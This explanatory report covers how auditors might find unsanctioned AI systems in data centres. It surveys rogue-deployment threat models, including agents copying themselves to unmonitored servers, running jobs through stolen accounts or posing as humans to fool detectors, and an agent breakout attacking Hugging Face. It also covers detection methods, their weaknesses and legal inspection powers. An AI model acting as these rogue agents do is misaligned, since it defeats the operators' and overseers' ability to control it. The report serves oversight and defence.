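# Auditing data centres for unsanctioned AI systems and for workloads with no human customer

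## What the audit looks for and what a data centre contains

An audit for unsanctioned AI systems examines the work that a data centre's computers do. The auditor checks whether someone entitled to do so requested each job, and whether any AI system is running without permission. No published method answers both questions for a whole facility. Existing methods come mostly from research on AI treaties and on the regulation of cloud companies, and were designed to find somewhat different things.

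A job with a known owner can still contain an unapproved AI system. For example, a firm might rent machines to test its software, and a program inside those tests might start an AI model that nobody at the firm approved. Conversely, a job whose owner nobody can name may turn out to be a forgotten backup.

A *workload* is a computing job or continuing service that runs on a data centre's machines. Its *authorisation chain* is the record that links it, through every delegation, to an identified person or organisation that permitted it. A job that a timer starts automatically can have a valid chain. An *unsanctioned AI system* is one that runs without permission from anyone entitled to give it.

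### The machines and the companies

The chips that matter most are *accelerators*, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which are built to do the vast numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models need. Several of them sit in a *server*, a single computer with its own memory and storage. A *cluster* is a group of linked servers that can work on one job together, and a data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. An inspector who has accounted for one cluster therefore may not have accounted for the whole building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a hidden cluster inside a known data centre as a separate way to cheat.

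The *operator* is the company that runs the data centre. A *customer* is a person or organisation with an account under which workloads run. In the simplest arrangement, the operator rents out machines by the hour and the customer decides what to run on them. But some leading AI developers run their own data centres, so one company may build the model, manage the machines and be its own largest customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a company should not escape oversight by labelling its usage internal.

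Most AI workloads are either training or inference. *Training* adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the largest training runs use thousands of connected accelerators for weeks or months. *Inference* runs the finished model to produce output. It needs far less communication between chips, so a much smaller set of machines can do it. An AI system acting in the world is doing inference, so the auditor is often looking for something much smaller than a training run.

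The systems of most concern are *AI agents*, which are models that take a series of actions with software tools, with little or no human direction between them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on office computers, describes how an agent has the privileges of its user and can install software, write scripts and schedule tasks by itself. The same mechanism could also operate in a data centre, where an agent with a cloud customer's credentials could start workloads that the customer never asked for, and the log would show the customer's name.

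### Who can see what

No single party sees everything that happens in a rented data centre. The table gives the usual position, from the building upwards.

| Layer | What an observer can learn there | Who ordinarily has access |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Number of machines, power draw, cabling | Operator |
| Chip | How hard each accelerator is working and how much memory it uses | Operator, in many facilities; often the customer too |
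| Host software, which allots machines to accounts | Which account holds which server, and for how long | Operator |
| Customer's software | Code, data and models | Customer |
| Model requests | Instructions that reach a model, and its answers | Whoever runs the model as a service; each user sees only their own |

Heim and colleagues pieced together what operators record by reading their privacy policies and talking to the companies. Operators already keep billing records of the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use, which a customer can hardly falsify. Names, addresses and other identity details are easier to fake. Operators also collect readings known as *telemetry*. They need cluster-level telemetry, such as power consumption and the traffic between servers, for maintenance, and some also collect telemetry from individual accelerators.

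By design, an operator typically cannot inspect a customer's code and data. It can tell that one account kept sixteen accelerators busy all weekend, but not whether the customer's staff or a stray agent was responsible. This barrier largely disappears where the operator is also the AI developer, since the same company holds every layer in the table.

### Three places to look

An unsanctioned system could run in a customer's account, on an AI developer's own cluster, or on undeclared hardware. An auditor's chance of finding it differs greatly between these cases.

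A system in a customer's account runs under the name of someone who pays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across organisations, describes one way this could happen. An organisation believes it has shut down some agents, but copies keep running without oversight, consuming resources and taking actions that outsiders can trace to the organisation. The analysis also considers agents that obtain computing power for themselves, in which case the customer on record might not exist. With the operator's cooperation, an auditor can find out who holds the account, which machines it uses and for how long. Seeing inside the account also requires the customer's cooperation, or a legal power to compel it.

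An AI developer's newest models run first on its own cluster. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, use the term internal deployment for the use of AI systems within the company that develops them. The best evidence on whether humans could lose control of such systems there comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, studied whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

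That is a judgement about what agents could have done, and it rests partly on information that the companies chose to share. Each company could redact non-public information or leave the exercise without any public notice. METR also expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so the reassuring half of its conclusion is likely to date quickly. If the company admits an auditor, though, this is the most accessible of the three places, because one company can give access to every layer. The auditor does lose the arm's-length record, since internal work may have no contract behind it and no outside customer who would query an extra item on the bill.

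Undeclared hardware is the hardest case. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI from public information, considers agents that run entirely on their owner's machines with models anyone can download. These agents have no billing relationship, and no third party can see what they are doing. A physical count may find the machines if they are inside the audited building, but the audit cannot reach machines anywhere else, and finding those falls to people who track chip sales or gather intelligence. A clean result at one facility is no evidence that other facilities are free of copies of the same model.

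An older definition of "rogue deployment", from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, can apply in any of these places. It covers any deployment of a developer's model that lacks the developer's safety measures. The examples are an AI that hacks its own data centre and runs itself there in secret, an AI that copies itself to unmonitored servers, and a thief who runs a stolen model. The thief's copy would not meet METR's definition, because a human knowingly runs it. Agents that nobody permitted might run with every safety measure still switched on, and would then fall outside Redwood's definition. An audit that checks for permission is closer to METR's definition but wider, since it also covers an employee who knowingly runs an agent the firm has forbidden.

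### From training runs to stray agents

The idea of checking what AI chips are doing began with large training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to verify that nobody had trained a model in breach of agreed rules. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model then in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of the whole training process. Inspectors would sample chips and check, with the developer, that retraining from the transcript would produce the saved snapshots. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could amass a secret stock.

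Shavit acknowledged that the scheme misses small training runs and models that have already been trained and copied, since a copy can run on consumer GPUs. Shavit also noted that by 2023 buyers already had hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips, many without the security features the scheme needs. These omissions are serious for a search aimed at running agents, because a copied model on a handful of machines is exactly what the auditor would like to find.

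Heim and colleagues shifted attention from the chip to the company that rents it out. They compared cloud companies to banks, which must know who their customers are and ask about suspicious transactions. They proposed that cloud companies secure their facilities, keep records, verify what customers tell them about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. They mention only in passing that an AI system itself might be the culprit, giving the example of one that spreads like a computer worm. A cloud company can easily close an account, but in 2024 they judged that it could not single out a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

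Baker and colleagues supplied the division that fits the present audit best. Writing about agreements between states, they separate *declared* uses of computing power, which an organisation has reported, from *undeclared* uses, which it has not. Each half then splits in two:

- For declared uses, the inspector checks (1A) that the reported work is what the machines really did, and (1B) that this work complies with the rules.
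- For undeclared uses, the inspector checks (2A) that no unreported work ran on known clusters, and (2B) that there are no hidden clusters.

A scheme is only about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because cheats will choose the one least likely to catch them. Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent layers of verification for carrying out the checks, and warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested. An audit of a single data centre is mainly an attempt at 2A, with 1A in support. It covers 2B only inside the building.

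Later proposals take up parts of this scheme. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) address 1A and 2A by designing a device to fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre. They mention autonomous misaligned agents among the risks of AI, and they exclude hidden hardware from their scope. The device is meant to stop anyone from secretly taking out the results of a covert workload, but it would not directly prevent the workload itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, includes a rule that AI systems must be on an approved list before deployment, even for internal use. Such a list would help an auditor, because it is hard to check whether a system is permitted without a record of what has been permitted.

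*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which grades audits of AI companies by the assurance they offer, gives a clearer idea of how much effort this might take. An audit at a modest level cannot detect undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems, among other things. A more demanding audit could find major undisclosed training runs if it includes adequate *compute accounting*, the check that declared workloads add up to the total work the chips did. Only an audit at the highest level, which borrows its standard from arms control, could find relatively small hidden inference jobs. The grades are proposed targets for audits rather than a record of what audits have caught.

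All of this work focuses mainly on human rule-breakers, and several of its assumptions change when the suspect is software. Shavit considers a company or government that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Baker and colleagues worry about an organisation that declares its work falsely, or one that declares honestly and hopes nobody notices a violation. With a stray agent, an organisation can also make a wrong declaration in good faith, omitting the agent because nobody there knows about it. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes may then reveal nothing.

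An operator with a stray agent on its machines may want to find it as much as the auditor does, and may hand over records that a cheating company would withhold. But even when the operator acts in good faith, the auditor has to check whether the agent could have altered those records. A valid account name is also weaker evidence that a workload is authorised, because an agent can act with its user's privileges.

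### An example facility

Size also changes, and the difference is easier to see with an invented data centre. The *example facility* has 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each, or 10,000 accelerators in total. It serves 400 customers and also runs the operator's own jobs. In a 30-day month, its accelerators have a combined 7.2 million hours of working time.

Baker and colleagues set out to verify uses of computing power that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. A job at the low end of that range, 2,000 accelerators for two months, would fill a fifth of the example facility. A group of agents that occupied one server for a month would use 5,760 accelerator-hours, or 0.08 per cent of the facility's monthly total. An operator who could account for 99.9 per cent of a month's accelerator time would easily notice the large job but could miss the agents. Baker and colleagues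 concede that powerful AI may not need to run at scale to be dangerous.

An audit of the example facility would begin by stating exactly what the auditor means to establish, including what counts as human permission. After obtaining legal access, the auditor counts the accelerators, accounts for how their time was used, and traces each workload to a customer. Hardware readings help to show what kind of work each workload does, and records that nobody can alter without detection help to show whether the customer declared it truthfully. After these checks, the auditor searches for unsanctioned agents inside accounts that otherwise look in order. The auditor must protect customers' secrets throughout, and someone must decide what to do about each *flag*, a result that marks a workload for further inquiry.

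## Telling human-initiated work from autonomous work

Almost every well-run data centre has some workloads that do not come from human customers, so an auditor could rarely confirm truthfully that they all do, even if an operator asked for that reassurance.

Taken literally, a *human customer's workload* is one that a person asked for, under an account that belongs to that person or their organisation. Plenty of ordinary work lacks a human request, a customer's account, or both. The table applies the definition to seven cases.

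| Case | Did a person ask for this run? | Is there a customer's account? | Is the work legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone types a question into a chatbot | Yes | Yes, the chatbot company's | Yes |
| A timer starts a firm's backup every night | No, though someone once set the timer | Yes | Yes, if the firm still wants it |
| A person starts an agent, which starts fifty others | Only for the first agent | Yes | Yes, if the person allowed it |
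| An AI developer's agents run experiments on its own cluster | Sometimes | No outside customer | Yes, if the company approved them |
| The operator's software tests a faulty server | No | No | Yes |
| An agent runs jobs through a stolen account | No | Yes, the victim's | No |
| A person rents machines on an AI system's behalf | Yes | Yes | Only if someone entitled to permit the system has done so |

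The literal claim fails for the backup, the fifty agents, the developer's experiments and the server test, all of which can be lawful. An operator could partly fix this by counting itself as a customer, which would supply the missing accounts but not a person who asked for each run.

The claim also fails to exclude work that an auditor would want to find. If an AI system uses a stolen account, its jobs look correct in the billing records because the account belongs to a real customer. Someone who rents machines on an AI system's behalf is a human customer, even if the system chooses everything that runs on them.

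The claim could be read more loosely, so that a workload counts as human-initiated if a person appears anywhere in its history, but every workload would then pass and an auditor would learn nothing by confirming it. The nightly backup would pass because somebody set the timer, and the agent with the stolen account would pass because people wrote its software and trained its model.

Even a question typed into a chatbot is hard to classify as human-initiated work. The person who types it is usually a customer of the chatbot company, which is a customer of the data centre. The data centre's workload is the chatbot service, which no single user requested and which runs both before and after the question arrives.

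### Started by a person, carried on by a machine

The same job is often both human-initiated and autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, uses the OECD's definition of autonomy as an agent's ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. This ability is a matter of degree and depends on how people set the agent up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a designer can change an agent's autonomy without changing its capabilities, and proposes measuring autonomy by how much user involvement the agent requires to finish a task. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether anyone is supervising a model just by identifying it on a server.

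Coding agents, which write and test software, are the best-documented example. *TraceLab* (2026) describes how one of them handles a user's request. The model either answers or calls a tool, such as a program that runs tests. The tool's output goes back to the model, which may call another tool, and this repeats until the model returns a final answer. The user's request triggers the first model call, and software generates the rest.

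Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how long such a loop runs unattended in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers timed each turn from when the agent began working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. A 25-minute limit, which fewer than one turn in a thousand exceeded in early October, would have flagged considerably more legitimate work by January.

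Supervision also changed with experience. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in, so counting approvals would understate how much they supervised.

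Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers whose software sends requests to its models through an application programming interface (API), and used Claude to classify human involvement in each call from its context. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, ranging from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. They cover only one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

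Inside AI companies, agents can work for much longer on much vaguer instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project, published in April 2026, in which people chose a problem and left nine agents to propose hypotheses, choose and run experiments, and share findings. The agents worked for more than 800 hours in total, and the computing cost roughly $18,000. If they divided the time evenly, each ran for nearly four days.

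Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It also reports the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that a person gives a broad instruction and monitors the work, and the AI can do most of it. Anthropic rated no area it measured as fully autonomous. Outsiders cannot easily check these ratings, which are Anthropic's own and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, draw on internal work records such as Slack messages. But even if the 26 per cent figure is quite inaccurate, the literal claim would misdescribe a large part of the work on such a company's cluster.

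### Why the chips cannot settle it

The hardware behaves the same way whether a person or a program makes a request. When a request reaches a language model, software converts the text into numbers, and the accelerators combine those numbers with the model's parameters to produce the next fragment of text. They repeat this until the answer is complete. The calculation depends on the text, the model and the settings, so if these are the same, the accelerators do the same arithmetic for a student as for a script.

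The form of a message also doesn't help much in telling whether a person initiated the work. When someone types into a chat window, the web page packages the words and sends them as a message. A program that uses the API sends the same sort of message without the window, so both reach the data centre as machine messages.

Human conversations are hard to tell from autonomous work by the shape of their requests, because the two look so similar. *Vesta* (2026), a study of how to schedule requests to language models, explains why. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the client software resends the whole context every time. Each request therefore begins with everything in the previous request and adds the new material at the end, whether that material came from a user or a tool.

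Whoever runs the model as a service can sometimes see more. *SMetric* (2026) analyses two clusters, each with thousands of accelerators or more, that served a commercial coding agent during two peak hours on 29 May 2026. Its records note whether a human or the agent triggered each request, but the requests carried no session identifier, so the researchers had to work out afterwards which ones belonged to the same session. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, which it built, but has no reliable way to link the separate requests that customers' agents send through its API.

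The label "human" or "agent" thus comes from the software around the model, and an auditor has to trust that software. If a customer rents bare machines and runs its own model, the operator would usually have no such label, and hardware readings do not provide one.

### Clues from timing and content

If the requests aren't labelled, an investigator could look for clues in how they behave, such as their pace. An agent can send its next request as soon as a tool finishes, while a person has to read and think. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces in which the median gap between requests was close to zero in agent loops, compared with two to five seconds in interactive human use.

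A gap near zero is good evidence that a program sent the request, but it is no evidence against a person having started the program or watching it. Agents can also be slow. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of records from three deployed applications, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent. Sessions spent far more time idle than executing, and users paused to think and to approve actions. Over a day, a fast agent with a slow supervisor could therefore have an average gap similar to a person's.

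Time of day is another clue. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) covers 11.7 million model requests in 948,400 sessions over two weeks on a large platform. Work triggered by agents was spread more evenly across the day than work triggered by users, which followed working hours. The study compares the two groups as a whole and does not use this difference to classify individual jobs. Activity outside office hours can also come from nightly backups or from a company with staff on several continents.

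Request volume would be a poor way to identify autonomous work. In the same records, the busiest 5 per cent of sessions produced 56.1 per cent of all requests, and most requests in that group came from sessions that contained only user-triggered tasks.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to infer autonomy from the timing of posts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a framework with a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent every few hours to read the forum and perhaps post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a human telling it to post would make the intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. If an agent posts every four hours, give or take one hour, the coefficient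 is about 0.25. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, the method classified 15.3 per cent as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. It left the other 29.9 per cent unclassified because they fell in between.

Li had no list of which agents people were really steering, so tested the method using a security breach that took the forum offline for about 44 hours. Afterwards, every agent needed someone to log it in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This fits the theory, since attentive owners would be the first to notice the outage. But it shows only that irregular agents had attentive owners, not that those owners prompted the irregular posts.

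Li expected the content of posts and the profiles of the agents' owners to agree with the timing, but found no significant association between timing and either one. Li concludes that content and timing capture separate kinds of human influence. That is possible, but two further tests still failed to support the classification.

*Form Without Function* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. It found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting on Moltbook near the end of its observation period. One had produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no human could manage. The two studies' measures differ slightly because Li left out comments. Still, a machine can plainly produce irregular timing. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists several mundane causes, including replies to other users, limits on how often a program may send requests,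 and a laptop shutting down. It sensibly concludes that strict regularity around the clock for a week or more can prove automation, but that irregularity cannot prove a person was involved.

Content might be a better way to tell human-initiated work from autonomous work, for someone who can read it. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always correct when it judged that a tool call had no human involved. Its mistakes were mostly calls it judged to have a human involved when none was, which is a problem for this audit because an unsupervised agent could pass as supervised. Claude also needed the full conversation behind each call, which the operator of a rented data centre typically cannot inspect.

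### Clues from how agents use websites

Researchers have published better error rates for the related problem of recognising agents that browse the web. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven commercial and open-source agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 attempts. Fifty-six students did the same tasks, producing 546 human records. The researchers then trained a classifier on 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse movement.

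Detection was almost perfect, with an F1 score of 0.9994. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The agents were easy to detect because several pasted text instead of typing it, and their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked.

The score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80 when Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task that was not in its training data. Some of that drop may come from confusing one agent with another, because the classifier had to identify the specific agent as well as distinguish agents from humans. Adding technical details of the browser brought the score back above 0.93. But the classifier was trained on only these seven agents and one group of undergraduates, and it was not designed to identify an unfamiliar agent. Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's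 free bot-blocking service on the seven agents. It fully blocked only one, which is listed in Cloudflare's bot directory and had probably identified itself.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that could classify a session only as human or bot, using 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through a common automation tool. Three of the four detectors classified 30 to 39 per cent of these sessions as human. With "agent" as a third option, the detectors identified every agent, even when the agents imitated human cursor movements.

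The signal behind this result came from the automation tool, which does not produce the raw stream of events that a physical mouse does. It had nothing to do with how the agent reasoned. The human data also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents did tasks such as filling in forms and reading pages, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the tasks.

Choudhary and colleagues warn that a perfect score can mislead. One feature, used on its own, flagged every agent but also flagged every human, so only a third of its detections were right.

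Much of this may not carry over to a data centre. Websites can track pointer movements, but a data centre mostly receives commands and programs, and its legitimate human customers routinely use scripts. The browser studies could help to protect the web page on which a customer orders machines, but they did not test whether human-initiated workloads can be distinguished from autonomous ones once the machines are running. An operator would also need suitable training data, which a facility with 400 customers would struggle to collect. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that reliable passive detection generally requires large, diverse and representative datasets, which favours companies that see a great deal of web traffic.

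### Behaviour as a reason to ask

A weak clue can still be useful if acting on it takes little effort. Suppose that one of the example facility's 400 customers has a stray agent in its account, and that a behavioural test catches 70 per cent of such agents but wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary accounts. These rates are invented, though Choudhary and colleagues found a 30 per cent miss rate for one of their detectors. The test would flag about 20 innocent accounts and have a 70 per cent chance of flagging the right one.

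That evidence is too weak to justify closing 21 accounts, but the test would have cut the list from 400 to 21, and an operator could contact that many customers in a day or two. Comparing an account with its own past should be more informative than comparing it with an average human. If a small firm's jobs have followed office hours for two years and then start running through the night, the operator can reasonably ask the firm whether it knows why.

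One reason not to rely on this kind of detection for long is that agents can disguise themselves as people. Wang and colleagues found that current agents do not actively evade detection by default, but they expect an arms race as agents get better at imitating people. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that a classifier recognised agents in their default form but classified them as human once their input imitated people's. Choudhary and colleagues tested a different detector, so this result does not strictly contradict theirs, but it shows that near-perfect accuracy can be short-lived.

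The other part, that legitimate work increasingly looks autonomous, is more damaging and would hold even if no agent ever disguised itself. A flawless agent detector on Anthropic's internal platform would have returned about 30,000 results at any moment in August 2026, and a stray agent would have been one more entry on that list. As people hand longer tasks to agents and check in less often, the same thing will happen in rented accounts. Detecting an agent then gives an auditor very little evidence about whether anyone permitted it, which is what the audit is meant to establish.

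### A claim that an auditor can test

A better claim is that every workload has an unbroken authorisation chain to an identified party who knows about it and can stop it. This claim doesn't depend on who or what typed the command. The party may be a person or an organisation, but an organisation has to name someone who can answer for the workload.

An auditor can test this claim, unlike the original. The auditor picks a workload, traces its chain back to the party at the end, and asks that party what the workload is for and how they would stop it. The auditor has to reach them outside the account, since an agent that controls a stolen account might also be able to answer its messages. If a link is missing, or the named party has never heard of the job, the claim is false for that workload.

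The seven cases now sort more sensibly:

- The chatbot passes because the company that offers it knows about the service and can switch it off.
- The backup passes if someone at the firm is still responsible for it. If the employee who set the timer left two years ago and nobody took over, it fails, even though it is probably harmless.
- The fifty agents pass if the records lead from each one back to the person who started the first, and if that person allowed the delegation and can stop them all.
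- The developer's experiments and the operator's server test pass once each has a named person in charge, with no need to invent a customer.
- The agent with the stolen account fails as soon as the auditor reaches the real account holder.
- The person who rents machines on an AI system's behalf passes only if they know what is running, can end it, and had the right to permit it.

A workable standard for "knows of it" is that the responsible party knows that agents of this kind are running, what they are for and what limits they have, and can look up any particular one. The standard cannot require watching every action. Anthropic's monitoring system, for example, flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human.

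A record of an agent's owner does not establish who is acting through it. Security researchers found that Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of about 88 each, and that the exposed system let people post as agents they did not own. IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?* mentions one proposed remedy, a "human bound" token that ties an employee to an agent's actions, but such credentials also need checking.

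The replacement claim is considerably weaker, most obviously because it no longer covers whether people decide what the machines do. A cluster on which AI systems chose nearly every experiment could satisfy it, provided that someone had agreed to this and could stop the work. Limiting how much AI research AI systems may lead will require a separate rule.

An authorisation chain also does not establish that a workload is behaving well, because it covers the decision to run a job, and an agent may then do much that the people who approved the job did not anticipate. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for machine learning. OpenAI was running the test, so the workload had an identifiable owner, but nobody had asked for the attack. Zack Korman, the head of an AI security firm, says in ITPro's *After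 recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI had all the logs and still did not catch it.

Finally, the claim does not show whose idea a workload was. If an AI system persuades someone to rent machines, and that person understands what will run there, has the right to permit it and can shut it down, the chain is sound. Billing records do not show persuasion. Checking the claim does expose someone who has only lent a name and a credit card and cannot explain or stop the work.

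## Legal authority to inspect and the limits on it

An auditor has no general right to enter a data centre or read its records. Access has to come from a contract, a regulatory statute, a criminal or civil investigation, or an international agreement.

| Source of access | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can compel | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whatever the operator or customer agrees to show | Nothing directly, though refusal may be a breach of contract | Consent |
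| Domestic regulation | The records and premises that a statute covers | Documents, answers and sometimes entry, with penalties for refusal | A statute that covers the facility, but often no suspicion |
| Criminal or civil investigation | Evidence about suspected wrongdoing, including customers' code and data if there is a warrant | Documents, testimony and seizure of equipment | Probable cause for a search warrant, and less for a subpoena |
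| International agreement | Whatever the member states agree to open | Usually nothing until national law gives inspectors powers | A treaty and laws to carry it out |

Contract is the most flexible of these sources of authority. An operator can hire an auditor and give them access to its inventory, billing records and job logs without waiting for a new law. The auditor still needs customers' permission to examine their code and data, and that permission is easiest to get when customers sign or renew a rental agreement.

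Suppliers can also impose terms. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track its processors' locations for US government audits. But an operator with something to hide can refuse to sign a contract, or agree only to a narrow audit.

Criminal investigators can search in more depth, but only for evidence of a crime. A search warrant requires probable cause to believe that such evidence is in the place to be searched. It does not require a named suspect, and in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) the US Supreme Court allowed searches of premises whose owner is not suspected of a crime. Police could therefore search an operator's machines for traces of an unsanctioned AI agent without accusing the operator of anything.

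It is less clear when an agent's conduct amounts to a crime. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) argues that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have committed a felony. But most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. The law attributes states of mind to people and companies, so prosecutors may need to find a person at fault.

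Civil investigations can start with less. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and produce documents. This could reveal a company's records of a particular incident, but the FTC is not surveying everything that runs on the company's cluster. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have signalled plans to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

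International inspection is the least developed source of legal authority. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that proposals for it were still at a conceptual or early negotiating stage. One proposal would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Even a signed treaty would not remove domestic limits on searches. In the United States, for example, the 1998 statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention generally requires the government to get a warrant if a site's owner refuses an inspection.

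### American rules on cloud customers

The US government has tried several times to make cloud companies find out who uses their machines. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for them to identify foreign customers and to report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues pointed out that this left out domestic customers, and proposed extending the records to any customer who used as much computing power as the most advanced AI models need. A stray agent would use far less than that.

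The order also required reporting on large clusters, which Ansari describes as those exceeding 10²⁰ operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second. The example facility would probably not have had to report. If its 10,000 accelerators were Nvidia H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training, the total would be about 10¹⁹, a tenth of the threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

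The Commerce Department had by then proposed detailed rules, in January 2024. According to a summary by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), they would require cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, and would let the department restrict access for foreign users who posed a cyber threat. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces the proposal to executive orders from January 2021 and October 2023. Only the October 2023 order was rescinded, so the department could probably still adopt the identification duty, but the duty to report AI training has lost its original basis.

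The Department of Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, although the entry is based on a copy from March 2025. Even if the department adopted the rule, it would mainly help an auditor learn who opened an account, and would be much less useful for learning what ran on it.

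A newer rule comes closer to covering workloads. BIS (2026) announced it in November to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the same chips in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's measure of chip performance, or about 750 H100s by a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

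The rule gives foreign data centres a strong reason to keep good customer records. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS will presume that an exporter knows of a violation if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information to verify compliance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and their direct and indirect owners.

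One exception depends on the type of workload. No licence is needed if the data centre provides the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products or content, and the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale notes that the system must be used exclusively for this purpose and must not generate new content. Anyone relying on the exception therefore has to know everything the machines are running. An audit of workloads would establish this kind of fact, but the exception covers only one narrow type of work.

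The rule would still miss most unsanctioned agents. One server in the example facility has eight accelerators, about 1 per cent of the threshold. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, but an agent could run without permission in the account of a company based anywhere. It covers hardware sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it appears not to apply to a facility in the United States.

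Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority to control such access, which suggests that BIS doubted it already had that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports, but it has not become law. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

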